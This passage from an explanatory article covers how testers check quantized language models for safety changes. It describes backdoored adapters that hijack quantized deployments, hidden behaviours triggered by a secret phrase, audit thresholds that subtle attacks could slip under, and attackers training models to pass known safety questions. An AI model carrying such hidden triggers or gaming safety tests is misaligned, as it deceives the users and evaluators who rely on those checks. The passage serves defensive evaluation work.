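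Both versions also need to be scored the same way. In one of Singh's experiments, changing the rule for finding the final answer in a model's text raised its maths score from 23.2% to 56.6%, although the text was the same. That increase was larger than any effect of compression in the study.

These calculations concern average rates, so they can't rule out a rare or hidden behaviour. If a quantized model misbehaves at random in 1% of its replies, a tester needs about 300 replies for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the behaviour needs a secret phrase as well as quantization, a tester could ask any number of ordinary questions without triggering it.

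Comparing answers one by one within each category can catch some targeted attacks that an average would hide. The adapter audit in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* did this with 60 questions for each category of correct answer. New correct answers didn't offset new mistakes, and the testers rejected an adapter if the share of new mistakes in any category exceeded a limit.

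The high detection rate in that test was partly due to how blatant the attacks were. The limit was 12.5% for content moderation and 50% for the financial and function-calling adapters, so an adapter could start to misjudge nearly half of all negative financial news and still pass. With a lower limit, the test would catch subtler attacks but also reject more harmless adapters, because ordinary quantization causes mistakes too.

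When testers found a malicious adapter, they could often repair it. Training it on up to 256 trusted examples, while it ran on the quantized model, reduced the attack's average success rate to 6% for moderation and less than 1% for the other two tasks. The repair is specific to one quantization setting, so a user who switches to another may have to repeat it.

The problem is hardest for developers who release open weights, because other people quantize their models. Developers can't test every quantized version, since different publishers' conversions of the same model are rarely identical. They can still test the few formats that most people are likely to use and publish those files themselves. Kaya advises users to choose an 8-bit version if they have the memory, because no 8-bit version in the study showed a clear shift, and otherwise to compare each 4-bit version with its original.

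Many people quantize a model because they can't run the original, which makes that comparison difficult. A developer could help by publishing its safety questions along with the full-precision model's result on each one, as Singh recommends for benchmarks in general. Anyone could then test a quantized copy and compare the results question by question. The developer wouldn't have to release harmful replies, because a label marking each reply as a refusal or not is enough. It would be sensible to keep some questions private, though, since an attacker who knows the whole list could train a quantized model to pass it.
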